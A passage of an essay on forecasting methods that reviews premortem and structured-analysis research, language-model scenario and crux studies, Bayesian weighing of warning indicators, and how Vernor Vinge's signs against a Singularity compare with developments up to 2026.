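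Dickinson describes the fall in confidence as a reduction in overconfidence, but the experiment cannot show this. People are overconfident in a plan only if it is worse than they think, and nobody put this plan into practice. Losing confidence in a plan also means thinking it more likely to fail, so the fall could equally be the distortion Heuer warned about.

In a small experiment reported in *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) gave 53 students an email in which their university told everyone to change their passwords within five days of a possible security breach. One group imagined that this plan had failed completely, another that it had succeeded completely, and a third did an unrelated task. Confidence fell most in the group that imagined failure, with an effect of 0.81 standard deviations, which is large for psychology. The group that imagined success did not differ reliably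 from the control group. The failure and success groups both treated an outcome as certain, so certainty alone does not make people doubt a plan.

The same researchers compared 43 students who did a premortem either alone or with others, and found no difference in confidence. This is only mildly encouraging for a forecaster who works alone, because an experiment this small could reliably detect only a very large difference.

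Larger studies have found a drawback. In *Problems with Premortems*, Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021) ran three preregistered studies and a pilot with 2,345 people in all. Participants predicted basketball play-offs or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals, or solved anagrams, and then gave at least two reasons for an imagined result. Those who imagined failure became less confident, particularly compared with those who imagined success. But they blamed more of the failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, and less of it on their own skill or effort. They were no more likely to take steps to improve their results, such as doing research or revising a prediction.

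This matters most when forecasters write the history of their own mistake. Blaming a failed prediction on a war or a pandemic is more comfortable than blaming it on a bad argument that was visible all along, and it also produces the kind of history that depends on one dramatic trigger. Vinge deserves some credit for proposing causes that challenged the central argument in his own case for the Singularity.

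Evidence about the quality of reasons comes mainly from two studies of professionals. In 2009, Ken Trotman, Roger Simnett and Amna Khalifa had 111 auditors from a Big Four accounting firm look for possible frauds. Dickinson reports that those who used a premortem identified more risks, and better ones, than those who brainstormed.

In the most informative trial so far, Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016) assigned 51 experienced programme managers and engineers to premortems and 50 to brainstorming, in teams of four to six. Each team had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously used only a contact fuse. Senior faculty members then scored each risk for creativity and plausibility, without knowing which technique had produced it, and counted it as a "quality" risk only if it scored above 70 on both. According to *The premortem*, the premortem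 teams found significantly more quality risks and recommended more effective changes to the plan.

The torpedo scenario was also based on a real project, and the people who ran it had missed some serious risks. The panel could therefore check whether any team had named those risks, and the premortem teams did better. Of all the trials, this one comes closest to showing that assuming failure helps people find reasons that prove right.

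It is a single case, however, and the 101 people made up somewhere between 17 and 25 teams, a small sample for comparing teams. A team that lists more risks also has more chances to include the right one. Keysor and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which groups that brainstormed together produced fewer unique ideas than individuals did. If the premortem teams began with a few minutes of silent writing, as Klein recommends, that may have contributed as much to the gain as assuming failure did. A simple experiment could settle this by giving both groups the silent minutes.

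Dickinson could describe only five empirical studies of the premortem since Klein's article, although a Google search at the time returned 278,000 results. One of the five, a study of 187 undergraduates, measured how well team members took each other's perspectives.

### RAND's review of intelligence papers

American intelligence agencies call What If? analysis, premortems and similar methods structured analytic techniques, and greatly increased their use after the failures over Iraqi weapons of mass destruction. In 2016 Artner, Girven and Bruce, in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, published a pilot review for RAND of what the agencies had got in return. Their interviews suggested that none of the agencies routinely measured how often analysts used the techniques or whether the analysis improved. The three researchers therefore read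 63 finished papers themselves:

| Papers | Number read | Number that used a technique |
|---|---|---|
| CIA intelligence assessments, July 2014 | 29 | 6 |
| National Intelligence Council papers, July 2014 | 14 | 4 |
| Defense Intelligence Agency and CIA papers on four issues, 2013 | 20 | 8 |

Two of the four papers in the middle row used a technique only in a box or an appendix.

The 18 papers that used techniques generally considered a broader range of outcomes and implications. The others tended to forecast only that the status quo or current trends would continue, often without questioning the assumptions behind that forecast. The 2013 CIA training aid recommended scenarios partly to widen the range of outcomes analysts could imagine, and the review's findings are consistent with that aim.

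But the result is partly true by definition, because alternative scenarios were the most common technique in the sample, and a paper with four scenarios will always cover more outcomes than a paper with one forecast. The reviewers also knew which papers had used a technique, and analysts may have chosen techniques for questions that already had many plausible outcomes. A writer of retrospectives needs more varied reasons for one outcome, which is different from a broader range of outcomes.

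One National Intelligence Council paper used this exercise. Analysts from several agencies assumed that a damaging event had happened, then examined what could have triggered it, what would have affected its timing, and who might have carried it out and how. They gave no probability. Artner and colleagues thought the paper gave a strong warning of the danger and detailed how it could come about. They liked the indicators in the sample's scenario papers less, because some were too general to detect or measure easily.

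The review did not examine accuracy. According to the review, a reviewer would need to know the correct answer to each question, and a careless scoring system would reward analysts for easy calls. The few earlier experiments it found on other techniques had mixed results. In 2000 the Joint Military Intelligence College reported that structured hypothesis testing had markedly improved accuracy in one of two controlled experiments and had little effect in the other. A 2004 experiment by the Mitre Corporation tested a method in which analysts compare several hypotheses against all the evidence. It reduced confirmation bias only among participants with no professional background in intelligence, and the method was not designed for them.

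### Scenarios written by language models

A language model can write a hundred histories in the time an analyst takes to write one. This should overcome the habit of stopping after the first, if the histories give different causes for the outcome.

Research on generating ideas in general is discouraging. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) cites earlier work in which language models' ideas were more alike than those from a crowd of people. People who worked with a model also tended to produce more similar ideas and stories.

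Direct comparisons of scenarios are scarce and often dated. *Investigating the Perception of the Future in GPT-3, -3.5 and GPT-4* (2026) compared human scenarios with the output of three models, the newest of which came out in 2023. A typical instruction was to write a scenario about ecology in Europe in 2030, 2040 or 2050. Experts could not tell the machine-written scenarios from the human ones. GPT-3.5 used a narrow vocabulary and often left scenarios unfinished. A version of GPT-3 trained on human scenarios produced much more diverse text but took the most work to set up.

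These results don't show whether the models proposed different causes. The diversity measure counts unique words, so a model can raise its score by describing the same drought in different words. The human scenarios also averaged only 148 characters, which leaves little room for a chain of events.

*Polyscene* (2026), which treats scenario planning as a search for diversity, identifies a related gap in earlier software, which had no rule for deciding when a generated chain of events counts as a scenario. IBM's Scenario Planning Advisor, for instance, scored each chain by its estimated likelihood and then grouped the chains into scenarios. Anyone who generates many histories also needs a rule for deciding when two of them are really the same.

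*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule for identifying duplicates that would suit retrospectives well. It studies cruxes, which are questions on which a model's forecasts disagree and whose answers could have changed the conclusion, and it treats two cruxes as the same if the same evidence would confirm or refute both. By that rule, two histories that both attribute the lack of a Singularity to unmanageable software would count as one, even if the first ends in an air disaster and the second in a bankruptcy.

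Their main experiment tested whether a model can predict which questions will divide its forecasts. For each of 59 college basketball games, a model was given scouting reports and listed the likely cruxes. It also wrote nine separate forecasts from the same reports, and the researchers compared every pair to find where they differed. Before a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, the model listed free throws as possibly decisive. One point on which its forecasts differed was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. The researchers made a similar comparison using 15 questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, with about 30 forecasts for each.

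The cruxes the models listed in advance overlapped with those from their actual disagreements less than they would have if someone had pooled all the cruxes and divided them at random. Random division mixes the lists, so any two lists with different contents will overlap less than the mixed ones. The result shows that the two lists contained different kinds of question, perhaps partly because the advance questions were more general. It does not show that the models would have done better by guessing. Still, someone who asks a model once for the reasons behind an outcome will probably miss many of the points that emerge when it works through the problem repeatedly.

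How much repetition helps seems to depend on the subject. In the basketball games, the typical number of distinct cruxes rose from 4 with two forecasts to 28 with nine, and was still rising. On the Metaculus questions, which covered geopolitics, economics and technology and are closer to what an analyst would ask, it appeared to level off at about five. A small model wrote those forecasts, and a stronger one might find more. For now, the sensible procedure is to have a model write many histories separately and compare them in pairs, instead of asking it up front for a list of different causes.

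All the histories could still miss the cause that matters. CruxBench, a benchmark described by Reber and colleagues, comes closer to testing for this. It asks models to name a crux and measures how far the answer, once known, moves a prediction market. The best model scored 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for a baseline that chose the moment of the answer at random. Learning the result of a fair coin toss provides one bit, so traders learned very little from the answers to even the best model's cruxes. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) found that telling models to analyse hypothetical scenarios and carry out a premortem first did not measurably improve their forecasts.

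## Turning the story into indicators and weighing them

A plausible reason for an outcome is of little use to a forecaster until someone can check whether it is coming true, and the sentences in a retrospective are seldom specific enough to check. In the invented Soviet history, newspapers in Estonia, Georgia and Ukraine "began to attack the central government as well" in 1988. This doesn't specify how many newspapers, how often, or what counts as an attack. Soviet papers had complained about Moscow's ministries for decades, so a reader determined to find this sign could have found it in 1985.

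To make an indicator out of the sentence, the writer names something observable, a source that will show it, a threshold and a date:

| Part | In the history | In the indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Observable | Newspapers attack the central government | An article blames the Politburo or the central government by name for a problem in Ukraine |
| Source | None | *Pravda Ukrainy*, the Communist Party's Russian-language daily in Kiev |
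| Threshold | "began to" | Ten such articles within three months |
| Date | 1988 | By 31 December 1988 |

Each choice affects how much the writer can learn from the indicator. The party's own daily would probably turn against Moscow later than a student paper would, but its change would be stronger evidence. The writer should count similar articles in back issues before setting the threshold, because if the paper already printed eight in an ordinary quarter, ten would show very little. Setting a deadline lets the writer learn something even if the articles never appear. The deadline should apply to when the articles are published, because a report about them may reach Washington weeks later.

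Fixing the threshold before anyone is worried also helps. Pherson Associates' *Indicators* (2012), a set of training slides, includes a chart of foreign currency reserves from 1992 to 1995 with a warning line drawn across it. With that line, nobody has to decide during a crisis how low is too low. Vinge says what to watch, large software projects, but gives no threshold or date.

### What makes a sign worth watching

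American intelligence agencies began listing warning signs in about 1948, mostly steps the Soviet Union might take before starting a war. *A Handbook of Warning Intelligence* (Grabo, 1972), written at the US National Indications Center, has a chapter on these lists. The compilers drew on what any army has to do before it fights, the particular enemy's doctrine, and what that enemy had done in its last real crisis. They had good reason to prefer signs that would disrupt the enemy's own country to signs that took little effort. A government can easily threaten its neighbour on the radio, but it seldom calls up half a million reservists for show, because that takes them away from their jobs.

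Richards Heuer approached the subject from the psychology of judgement. His best-known method, the analysis of competing hypotheses, has analysts rate each piece of evidence against several explanations. According to Dhami et al. (2019), it ends with the analyst naming future indicators that would confirm or disconfirm a hypothesis. Heuer and Randolph Pherson expanded this work in a 2010 book, which the National Academies cite as the update of Heuer's original writings. The slides from Pherson's firm, which recommend that book, list five qualities of a good indicator. The explanations here apply them to the newspapers:

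- **Observable.** Somebody can actually collect it. American analysts could read a Kiev daily, but they could not read the minutes of the Ukrainian party's private meetings.
- **Valid.** It measures what it is meant to measure. The paper's circulation would be easy to observe but would say little about defiance of Moscow.
- **Reliable.** Two people who check it get the same answer. The slides warn about words such as "nervous" and "abnormal", which need a concrete definition.
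- **Stable.** It keeps its meaning over time. If Moscow ordered every paper in the country to criticise ministries, ten articles in Kiev would no longer suggest defiance.
- **Unique.** It points to one future and not to several.

Uniqueness is the most important property of an indicator, and it depends on how much more often the sign appears when X is on its way than when it isn't. The slides cover only half of this, describing an indicator of X as a set of events that would be very unlikely to occur together without X. A sign with a 2% chance of appearing with or without X meets that definition but is worthless.

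The slides offer a grid for comparing futures, called the Indicators Validator. Analysts write scenarios across the top and indicators down the side, then rate how likely each indicator is in each scenario, from highly likely to highly unlikely. They discard indicators that get few "unlikely" ratings, because such indicators fit almost any future.

This method can fail badly with retrospectives. Suppose the columns are the three histories of the Soviet collapse. "Republics pay their own police" occurs in all three, so the Validator would discard it, although it is one of the best signs that the state is breaking up. The grid also needs a column in which the Soviet Union survives. Otherwise it can only help distinguish one route to collapse from another.

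The five qualities are a practitioners' checklist that nobody has derived from a theory. Proctor (2024), a research fellow at the National Intelligence University, found surprisingly little agreement among American agencies even on how to define warning, and no underlying theory of practice. But a theory of how to weigh signs has existed since the eighteenth century.

### The arithmetic of a single sign

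Let H stand for "the outcome is coming" and E for "the indicator appears". The probability that both are true can be written in two ways, where the vertical bar means "given that":

P(E) × P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H)

The same holds if the outcome is not coming:

P(E) × P(not H | E) = P(not H) × P(E | not H)

Dividing the first equation by the second removes P(E), and leaves

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

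In the odds form of Bayes' theorem, the posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. The prior odds are the odds of the outcome before anyone checks for the sign, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the sign if the outcome is coming, divided by the chance of seeing it otherwise. Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* presents the rule to CIA readers as R = P × L.

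Suppose an analyst in 1985 gives the Soviet collapse a 10% chance, which is odds of 1 to 9. The analyst thinks the Kiev newspaper has a 60% chance of passing the threshold if the collapse is coming, and a 20% chance otherwise. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3, so if the newspaper passes the threshold, the odds triple to 3 to 9, or 1 to 3, which is a probability of 25%.

If the deadline passes without the sign appearing, the analyst uses the chances of *not* seeing it, which are 40% and 80%. The ratio is now 0.5, so the odds fall to 1 to 18, a probability of about 5%.

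Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 situations like this one, 100 end in collapse, and 60 of those show the sign. Of the other 900, 180 show it too. So 240 show the sign, and 60 of them, a quarter, end in collapse.

The analyst also has a 24% chance of moving up to 25% and a 76% chance of moving down to about 5%, and weighted by their probabilities, these results average to the original 10%. Anyone who expects a list of indicators to make them more worried, whatever it shows, has made a mistake.

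The retrospectives help estimate only one of the two probabilities, the chance of seeing the sign given collapse. Hostile newspapers occur in the history of runaway reform but not in the histories of bankruptcy or the second occupation. If runaway reform accounts for two-thirds of the ways the collapse might come, and the newspapers would pass the threshold in nine out of ten of those, the chance of the sign given collapse is 2/3 × 0.9 = 60%. The 20% chance of the sign without collapse has to come from a history in which the Soviet Union survives. Writers rarely produce that history because it describes the future everybody already expects, but without it they cannot tell whether the sign is more likely if collapse is coming. Zlotnick likewise required analysts to assume each hypothesis in turn and judge only how likely the evidence would be under it.

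Many sentences in a retrospective describe causes rather than symptoms, and these are harder to handle. Zlotnick's example was President Kennedy's public warnings in 1962 against putting missiles in Cuba. Kennedy hoped the warnings would stop the missiles, but an analyst applying the method mechanically might raise the odds of missiles, reasoning that Kennedy was more likely to issue warnings if they were on the way. Zlotnick's solution was to imagine even odds before the event and estimate what they would be after it. If an analyst thinks a sharp fall in the oil price would move an even bet on the Soviet collapse to 60%, the new odds are 3 to 2, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.5.

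Signs that outsiders might miss, such as the Ukrainian conscripts who fail to report for duty, need another adjustment. If the probabilities are still 60% and 20%, but outsiders have only an even chance of finding out, the chances of hearing about the sign are 30% and 10%. A confirmed report still has a ratio of 3. Hearing nothing has a ratio of 0.7 / 0.9, which lowers a 10% forecast to about 8%, compared with 5% if outsiders always found out. Even in a major crisis, intelligence agencies can expect to observe only a small fraction of the items on a long list, so hearing nothing about secret preparations is weak evidence.

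It is also easy to forget to count the absence of events as evidence, because news reports what happened. Schweitzer, in *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, describes how the CIA's Office of Political Research dealt with this in the 1970s. When it seemed necessary, the coordinator asked analysts to also rate how likely it was, under each hypothesis, that *only* the listed events would occur and be seen. Schweitzer also warned against entering a probability of zero. If an analyst says that a sign could not appear before a collapse, and it appears, the formula reduces the probability of collapse to zero and no later evidence can raise it.

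### Why most warnings of rare events are false alarms

A likelihood ratio of 10 is very good for a political indicator. For an outcome with a 1% prior, it turns odds of 1 to 99 into 10 to 99, a probability of only about 9%.

Suppose an agency watches 1,000 hypothetical countries, each with a 1% chance of a coup in the coming year. Its indicator appears before 80% of coups and in 8% of countries that have none. If ten countries have coups, the indicator appears in eight of them and in about 79 of the other 990. So about 79 of the 87 alarms are false, even though the indicator appeared before most of the coups. This happens because countries without coups outnumber those with them 99 to 1.

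A single sign would need a ratio above 99 to make the coup more likely than not. Two unrelated signs with a ratio of 10 each would also be just enough, since together they multiply the odds by 100. Two good signs are usually easier to find than one nearly perfect one.

Long lists of indicators make false alarms more common. If each of twenty unrelated signs has a 10% chance of appearing when the event is not coming, the chance that at least one appears is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Readers will soon stop paying attention to an analyst who reports every sign as a warning. The CIA's 2013 training aid lists fear of crying wolf among the reasons analysts hesitate to warn.

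But acting on an alarm that turns out to be false can still be reasonable. The indicator in the example raises the risk of a coup from 1% to 9%, and at 9% it is worth taking any precaution that would prevent a loss more than eleven times its cost. Moving embassy families out for a month might qualify, while sending in troops probably wouldn't. The analyst should report the 9%, so that readers can judge which precautions are worth taking and are not surprised when ten alarms out of eleven are false.

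Because surprises are rare, it is also hard to test whether an indicator works. Zlotnick pointed out that the situation a week from now is usually much the same as today, so an analyst who always predicts no change will have an excellent record. Testing a warning method on current events means waiting through many quiet weeks for a few surprises, and nobody can tell in advance which subjects will produce them.

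### Vivid, repeated, late and forgotten signs

Vivid details are the most likely to get too much weight. In Schweitzer's worked example, the Israeli finance minister says on the radio that the country's economic situation is one of "war and scarcity, not one of peace and prosperity". A writer looking back after a war would put that in the first paragraph. Schweitzer supposed that the minister had a 99% chance of saying it if Israel was planning to attack Syria within 30 days, and an 80% chance if it wasn't, since Israeli finances were poor in any case. The likelihood ratio is 1.24, which raises a prior of 10% to 12%. It would take eleven unrelated remarks with this ratio to make an attack more likely than not.

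Signs that share a cause are more misleading because each may look like good evidence on its own. The Pherson Associates slides reproduce a chart of political instability in Zambia that tracked two dozen signs quarterly from 1984 to mid-1986. Six were economic: general deterioration, less access to foreign funds, capital flight, unpopular policy changes, food and energy shortages, and inflation. A fall in the price of copper, Zambia's main export, could have caused all six.

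Suppose the government starts with a 5% chance of falling and each of the six economic signs has a likelihood ratio of 2. If the analyst multiplies all six ratios, the combined ratio is 64 and the probability rises to 77%. But if the signs are six measures of the same event, the combined ratio is only 2 and the probability is a little under 10%.

Analysts should judge how likely each new sign is *given the signs already seen*. If inflation nearly always follows capital flight in Zambia, whether or not the government is about to fall, then once capital has fled, inflation adds no evidence that it will. These probabilities are hard to estimate, and analysts tend to use simpler rules. When Schweitzer's participants thought that two items overlapped, they rated only one. Fisk, in *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute*, describes a coordinated list that merged two analysts' items, a Soviet diplomatic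 probe and a contact between American and Soviet officials, into a single event. A writer of retrospectives can group the indicators by cause and count only the strongest in each group, which loses some information but is much safer than multiplying them all.

Zlotnick showed that the same problem can make signs useless close to the event. For example, a large country threatens a small neighbour, puts its forces on alert and then moves troops to the border. The earlier threats have already ruled out a friendly outcome, and the only serious alternative to invasion is that the large country wants to frighten its neighbour into giving way. It would move troops for that purpose too, so the likelihood ratio of the movement is close to 1. The analyst learns almost nothing from it at the time, even though it looks like decisive evidence of invasion in hindsight.

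Evidence does not always get better as the hour of attack approaches, though Grabo called the belief that it does widely held. The invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 is a good example. Some of the Soviet units that crossed the border on the night of 20 August had mobilised and moved up to it in early May. Anyone who took this as a sign of attack within days would have been wrong for more than three months, and might well have stopped paying attention by August. Before suppressing the Hungarian revolt in 1956, by contrast, the Soviet army prepared in a few days. American agencies eventually stopped sorting most of their indicators into long-range and short-range.

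Reporting delays use up much of the warning that a late sign gives. Schweitzer's reports were at least three days old when they reached their readers, so if the Soviet generals refused to restore order four days before the end, readers would have had at most one day to act. Analysts can take much longer to believe what they see. The first two North Vietnamese regiments reached South Vietnam in the winter of 1964–65, and American specialists took ten months to accept that they were there. It helps to write the expected delay beside each indicator and drop any that give less warning than that.

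Slow changes may never cross a single threshold on a memorable day. The CIA training aid notes that industrial revolutions and similar transformations happen in plain sight but are spread too widely for any observer to monitor the whole. A composite index of several measures would suit such changes better than a single threshold, provided that the measures do not all depend on the same thing.

Some indicator lists go unused. Agencies sent their lists to collectors abroad, who kept them in a safe, and the analysts who had helped write them rarely consulted them. Those analysts did learn a good deal from writing the lists, though that was not the stated purpose. According to Pherson Associates, an outdated list can do harm by leading analysts to discard new evidence and by giving readers false reassurance. The people being observed may also learn what the indicators are and change their behaviour.

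Even correct evidence becomes outdated. In the summer of 1962, Soviet leaders gave public assurances that their military aid to Cuba was defensive. Zlotnick argued that these assurances were weaker evidence later than in July, because governments change their minds. Schweitzer's group handled this problem by recalculating each forecast from a fixed recent span of evidence and updating the starting probabilities at intervals. A six-year forecast needs a longer span of evidence than a 30-day one, but the same principle applies. If Gorbachev's colleagues had removed him in 1986, the 60% and 20% for the newspapers would both have needed changing the same week. Someone also has to notice when an indicator's deadline passes and lower the forecast.

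### How well analysts judge what a sign is worth

All of this depends on people being able to estimate likelihood ratios, and the evidence that they can is thin.

Fisk reports a trial from 1969, when several intelligence officers warned that the Soviet Union would probably attack China within a month. On 30 August, six senior analysts from six CIA offices put the probability of an attack during September at 20%, 20%, 25%, 35%, 40% and 85%. Each week they gave a new intuitive estimate and listed the events that had influenced them. They also judged how likely each event on the combined list would be if an attack was coming and if it was not. Applying Bayes' theorem to these judgments gave a second forecast for each analyst.

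The six analysts disagreed sharply about the evidence. When the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, visited Peking that September, one analyst saw the meeting as a strong sign that there would be no war, and another considered it irrelevant. Their starting estimates also mattered. If all six had agreed that the month's events were ten times as likely if no attack was coming, an analyst who started with a 20% probability of attack would have ended at about 2%, while the one who started at 85% would still have been at 36%.

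No attack came, so lower forecasts were better. For five of the six analysts, the calculated forecasts had always been lower than the intuitive ones. The exception was the analyst who thought Kosygin's visit irrelevant. But this was one event, and any procedure that lowered estimates would have done well. Fisk was careful not to claim that the method forecasts better in general, and valued it mainly because it showed which events each analyst had relied on.

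Schweitzer's later reports have the same limitation. They covered possible wars in Vietnam, on the Sino-Soviet border and in the Middle East, and their successes were all cases where war didn't break out. The calculations moved towards "no hostilities" sooner than the analysts' intuition did. That could reflect better judgement, or the method may just produce more extreme numbers. Telling which would require a case where war did break out. Schweitzer also found that most analysts could learn to give numbers, though a few needed constant retraining. When the chart showed analysts' names, some had shaded their ratings to steer the result.

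More recent experiments have used problems with known answers. In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami compared analysts who had just been trained in Heuer's analysis of competing hypotheses with colleagues from the same cohort who had not. The trained group was better at assessing how useful each piece of information was, but its final probabilities were slightly less accurate. Recognising a good indicator seems to be a separate skill from judging how much it should change a forecast.

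Heuer's method may contribute to the problem, because it favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it and does not multiply likelihood ratios. Suppose one sign favours an outcome by 20 to 1 and three others count against it by 1.2 to 1 each. Counting the signs gives three to one against the outcome, but multiplying the ratios gives more than 11 to 1 in its favour, assuming the signs are unrelated.

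Training in the arithmetic looks more promising. Mandel (2015), in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, gave 43 analysts sets of probability problems before and after brief instruction in how to represent and combine the information. Afterwards their answers agreed better with one another and with Bayes' theorem. Mandel tested them immediately after the instruction, on problems that supplied the information they needed. Someone working from a retrospective has to guess the 60% and the 20%, and multiplying them correctly doesn't make the guesses more accurate.

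The reliability of sources complicates the guess further. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments*, had 74 analysts and 175 non-experts rate how informative and useful reports were when the reliability of the source and the credibility of the content varied. Such ratings measure how useful people think a report is, which may differ considerably from its likelihood ratio. Suppose a sign has a 50% chance of occurring before a coup and a 0.5% chance otherwise, a ratio of 100, and the source always reports the sign when it occurs but has a 5% chance of reporting it when it hasn't. The chance of receiving a report is then 52.5% before a coup and about 5.5% otherwise, so the report's ratio is less than 10. With a 1% prior, an analyst who trusts the source completely will put the chance of a coup at about 50%, when the correct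 figure is about 9%.

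## How Vinge's signs compare with what happened

Between 1993 and 2008, Vinge listed enough signs to score in 2026. Few of them have thresholds or dates, so several verdicts depend on what the scorer decides to measure. In this table, "present" means that a sign of a future without a Singularity has appeared.

| Sign that no Singularity is coming | When Vinge listed it | What had happened by late 2026 | Verdict |
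|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware performance levels off in the early 2000s because engineers cannot automate design | 1993 | Heat stopped clock speeds from rising in about 2004, but total computing power kept growing | Absent, though it looked present in 2005 |
| Software remains the province of software engineering | 2007 | Developers train the most capable systems, which now write most of the code at one leading AI company | Absent |
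| Large projects fail beyond rescue, more and more spectacularly | 2005 and 2007 | Expensive failures continue, with no clear trend | Unclear |
| Demand for better hardware falls | 2007 | Four companies plan up to $740 billion of capital spending in 2026 | Absent |
| Entertainment and databases improve, but nobody has the software to exploit them | 2007, and partly 1993 | Both improved, and so did the software | Absent |
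| Strong AI does not arrive | 2007 | AI solves major problems in mathematics but does not surpass people at everything | Unclear |

### Chip speeds stalled on time, for a different reason

Judged by clock speed, Vinge's 1993 warning came true almost on schedule, and an analyst tracking that measure would have recorded the sign in 2005. Intel launched the first Pentium in the month of Vinge's talk, and it ran at up to 66 million cycles a second. By November 2004 Intel's fastest chip ran at 3.8 billion, about 58 times as fast. Intel had just cancelled a version that would have reached 4 billion, and over the next two decades the fastest desktop chips gained only about another 60%. John Hennessy and David Patterson, who wrote a standard textbook on computer design, estimate that single-processor performance grew by about 52% a year from 1986 to 2003, but by only 3.5% a year from 2015 to 2018.

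Vinge reasonably expected the stall to come from design work that nobody could automate. In Scientific American's *Gordon E. Moore*, the interviewer mentioned that people in the chip industry feared their design software would not keep up with Moore's Law. Moore, a co-founder of Intel, recalled that the company's 386 chip had gone through many iterations before it was fit to ship, and that Intel then worked extensively on better tools.

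Heat stopped clock speeds from rising. For decades engineers had lowered the voltage each time they shrank the transistors, so chips could run faster without getting hotter. By about 2004 they could not lower it much further because the transistors leaked too much current. Manufacturers therefore used their extra transistors to add more processors, working in parallel.

Total computing power did not stall. Thinking Machines, which held the 1992 workshop on the power of the brain, built the fastest computer on the first Top500 list of supercomputers, in June 1993. That computer performed about 60 billion calculations a second. El Capitan, an American machine that took first place in November 2024, performed 1.7 quintillion, about 29 million times as many. The record doubled about every 16 months on average from 2000 to 2024, although each doubling has taken about two years since 2013.

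It is much harder to say when hardware matched the brain, and AI became very capable without anyone settling the question. John Horgan, a sceptical science writer, put the brain at ten quadrillion operations a second in *The Singularity* (Zorpette and Horgan, 2008), a special report for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. He expected supercomputers to pass that figure within a decade, and a Japanese machine did so in 2011. Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, also thought that hardware was on track. But the most pessimistic estimate from the 1992 workshop put the gap between computers and the brain at a factor of ten billion, and by that estimate the supercomputer El Capitan would still be about 340 times too slow.

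In the 2005 version of the stalled future, *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) expected a few kinds of hardware to keep improving after the rest had levelled off. These were simple, large structures such as memory and the logic for digital signal processing, which is roughly the hardware that AI turned out to need. Signal processing consists largely of multiplying and adding numbers, and so does running a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting millions or billions of numerical weights. Most AI developers came to train their networks on graphics chips, which are big, repetitive arrays of simple arithmetic units.

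### Demand for hardware

In Vinge's 2007 story, customers stop buying better chips because they cannot use them. A year later, in *Signs of the singularity* (Vinge, 2008), his essay for the IEEE Spectrum report, he wrote that demand should continue as long as programmers can exploit the improvements.

It has continued. According to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026), Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Much of that is for data centres and their chips. The same four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to the technology site Tom's Hardware.

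Spending on this scale shows what executives expect to earn, and they could be wrong. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies laid far more optical fibre than their customers could use. Vinge wrote of failures so deep that "no amount of money can disguise" them, which implies that money can disguise shallower ones for a while. So the sign could still appear if buyers cancel their orders in 2028 because the new chips earn nothing. That would be about twenty years later than a reader of the 2007 talk might have expected.

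### How people make software

Vinge's first symptom in 2007 was that software creation "continues as the province of software engineering". Scoring it requires knowing the alternative he had in mind, which he described in the 2005 talk, under the scenario in which the Singularity is near. He predicted that software engineering would end, or more exactly split into three kinds of work. Programmers would prove some programs correct and build others from a specification by ordinary engineering. The rest would be what he called "Mongo Projects", very large things that people badly want but can specify only vaguely, although they are sure they will recognise success when they see it.

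He also expected programming to become, among other things, "an exercise in training/teaching". He predicted that the resulting software would waste far more computing power than even the most wasteful programmers of 2005 did, and that the waste would be hard to locate.

This is a good description of a large language model. No engineer can write a specification for a helpful answer, so developers train a network on a huge amount of text and then have people or other models rank its answers. The model performs billions of arithmetic operations to produce a single word, and researchers still have trouble working out what most of them are for. Vinge made many predictions, and some were bound to look good later, but this one has several parts that fit together.

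The trained systems now do a lot of the ordinary engineering too. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, 2026) takes its figure from a securities filing by Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude. According to the filing, the code contributed per engineer per day was also more than 45 times the 2024 level. Anthropic sells Claude to programmers and has good reason to publicise such numbers, though a company can be sued for false statements in a filing. A larger problem is that the numbers measure the quantity of code, while deciding what to build was always a large part of software engineering. Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review the work. Results from one AI company are also a poor guide to other kinds of employer, such as banks.

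The sign is absent in the sense Vinge cared about, because nobody builds the most powerful systems by deterministic engineering. But Claude mostly writes conventional code, which engineers can read, test and reject.

Vinge underestimated the range of programs that could be proved correct. He guessed in 2005 that such certainty would "remain with extremely-constrained applications", and for many years he was right. The best-known verified program, the operating-system core seL4, took 20 person-years to verify. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, sometimes after patching bugs it found in them.

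The proofs cover less than the number of libraries might suggest. For one library, written for RISC-V processors, Claude proved that single-threaded test programs built from it cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The proof does not cover longer inputs or multithreaded programs, and it does not show that the programs give correct answers. The seL4 team proved the much stronger result that their code does what its specification requires. Vinge's guess was therefore wrong about the range of software people can verify, but more accurate about how much they can prove about each piece.

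This wrong guess does not count against Vinge's belief in a Singularity, because he was describing the world just before one. If anything, very capable AI makes easily produced proofs more likely. Such proofs also undercut a joke in his 2007 notes, where he suggested that if progress stalled, programmers might finally have time to cleanly redo a century of "really crummy software", and added "(Yeah, right.)". Some of that repair has begun as a result of continued progress.

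### Failed projects, full databases and strong AI

The sign about failed projects was already present when Vinge listed it, so it could be informative only if it got stronger. Brand's summary of the 2007 talk gives examples of enormous projects that had already failed to run at the FBI, at the IRS and in air traffic control. The FBI abandoned its Virtual Case File system in 2005 after spending about $170 million.

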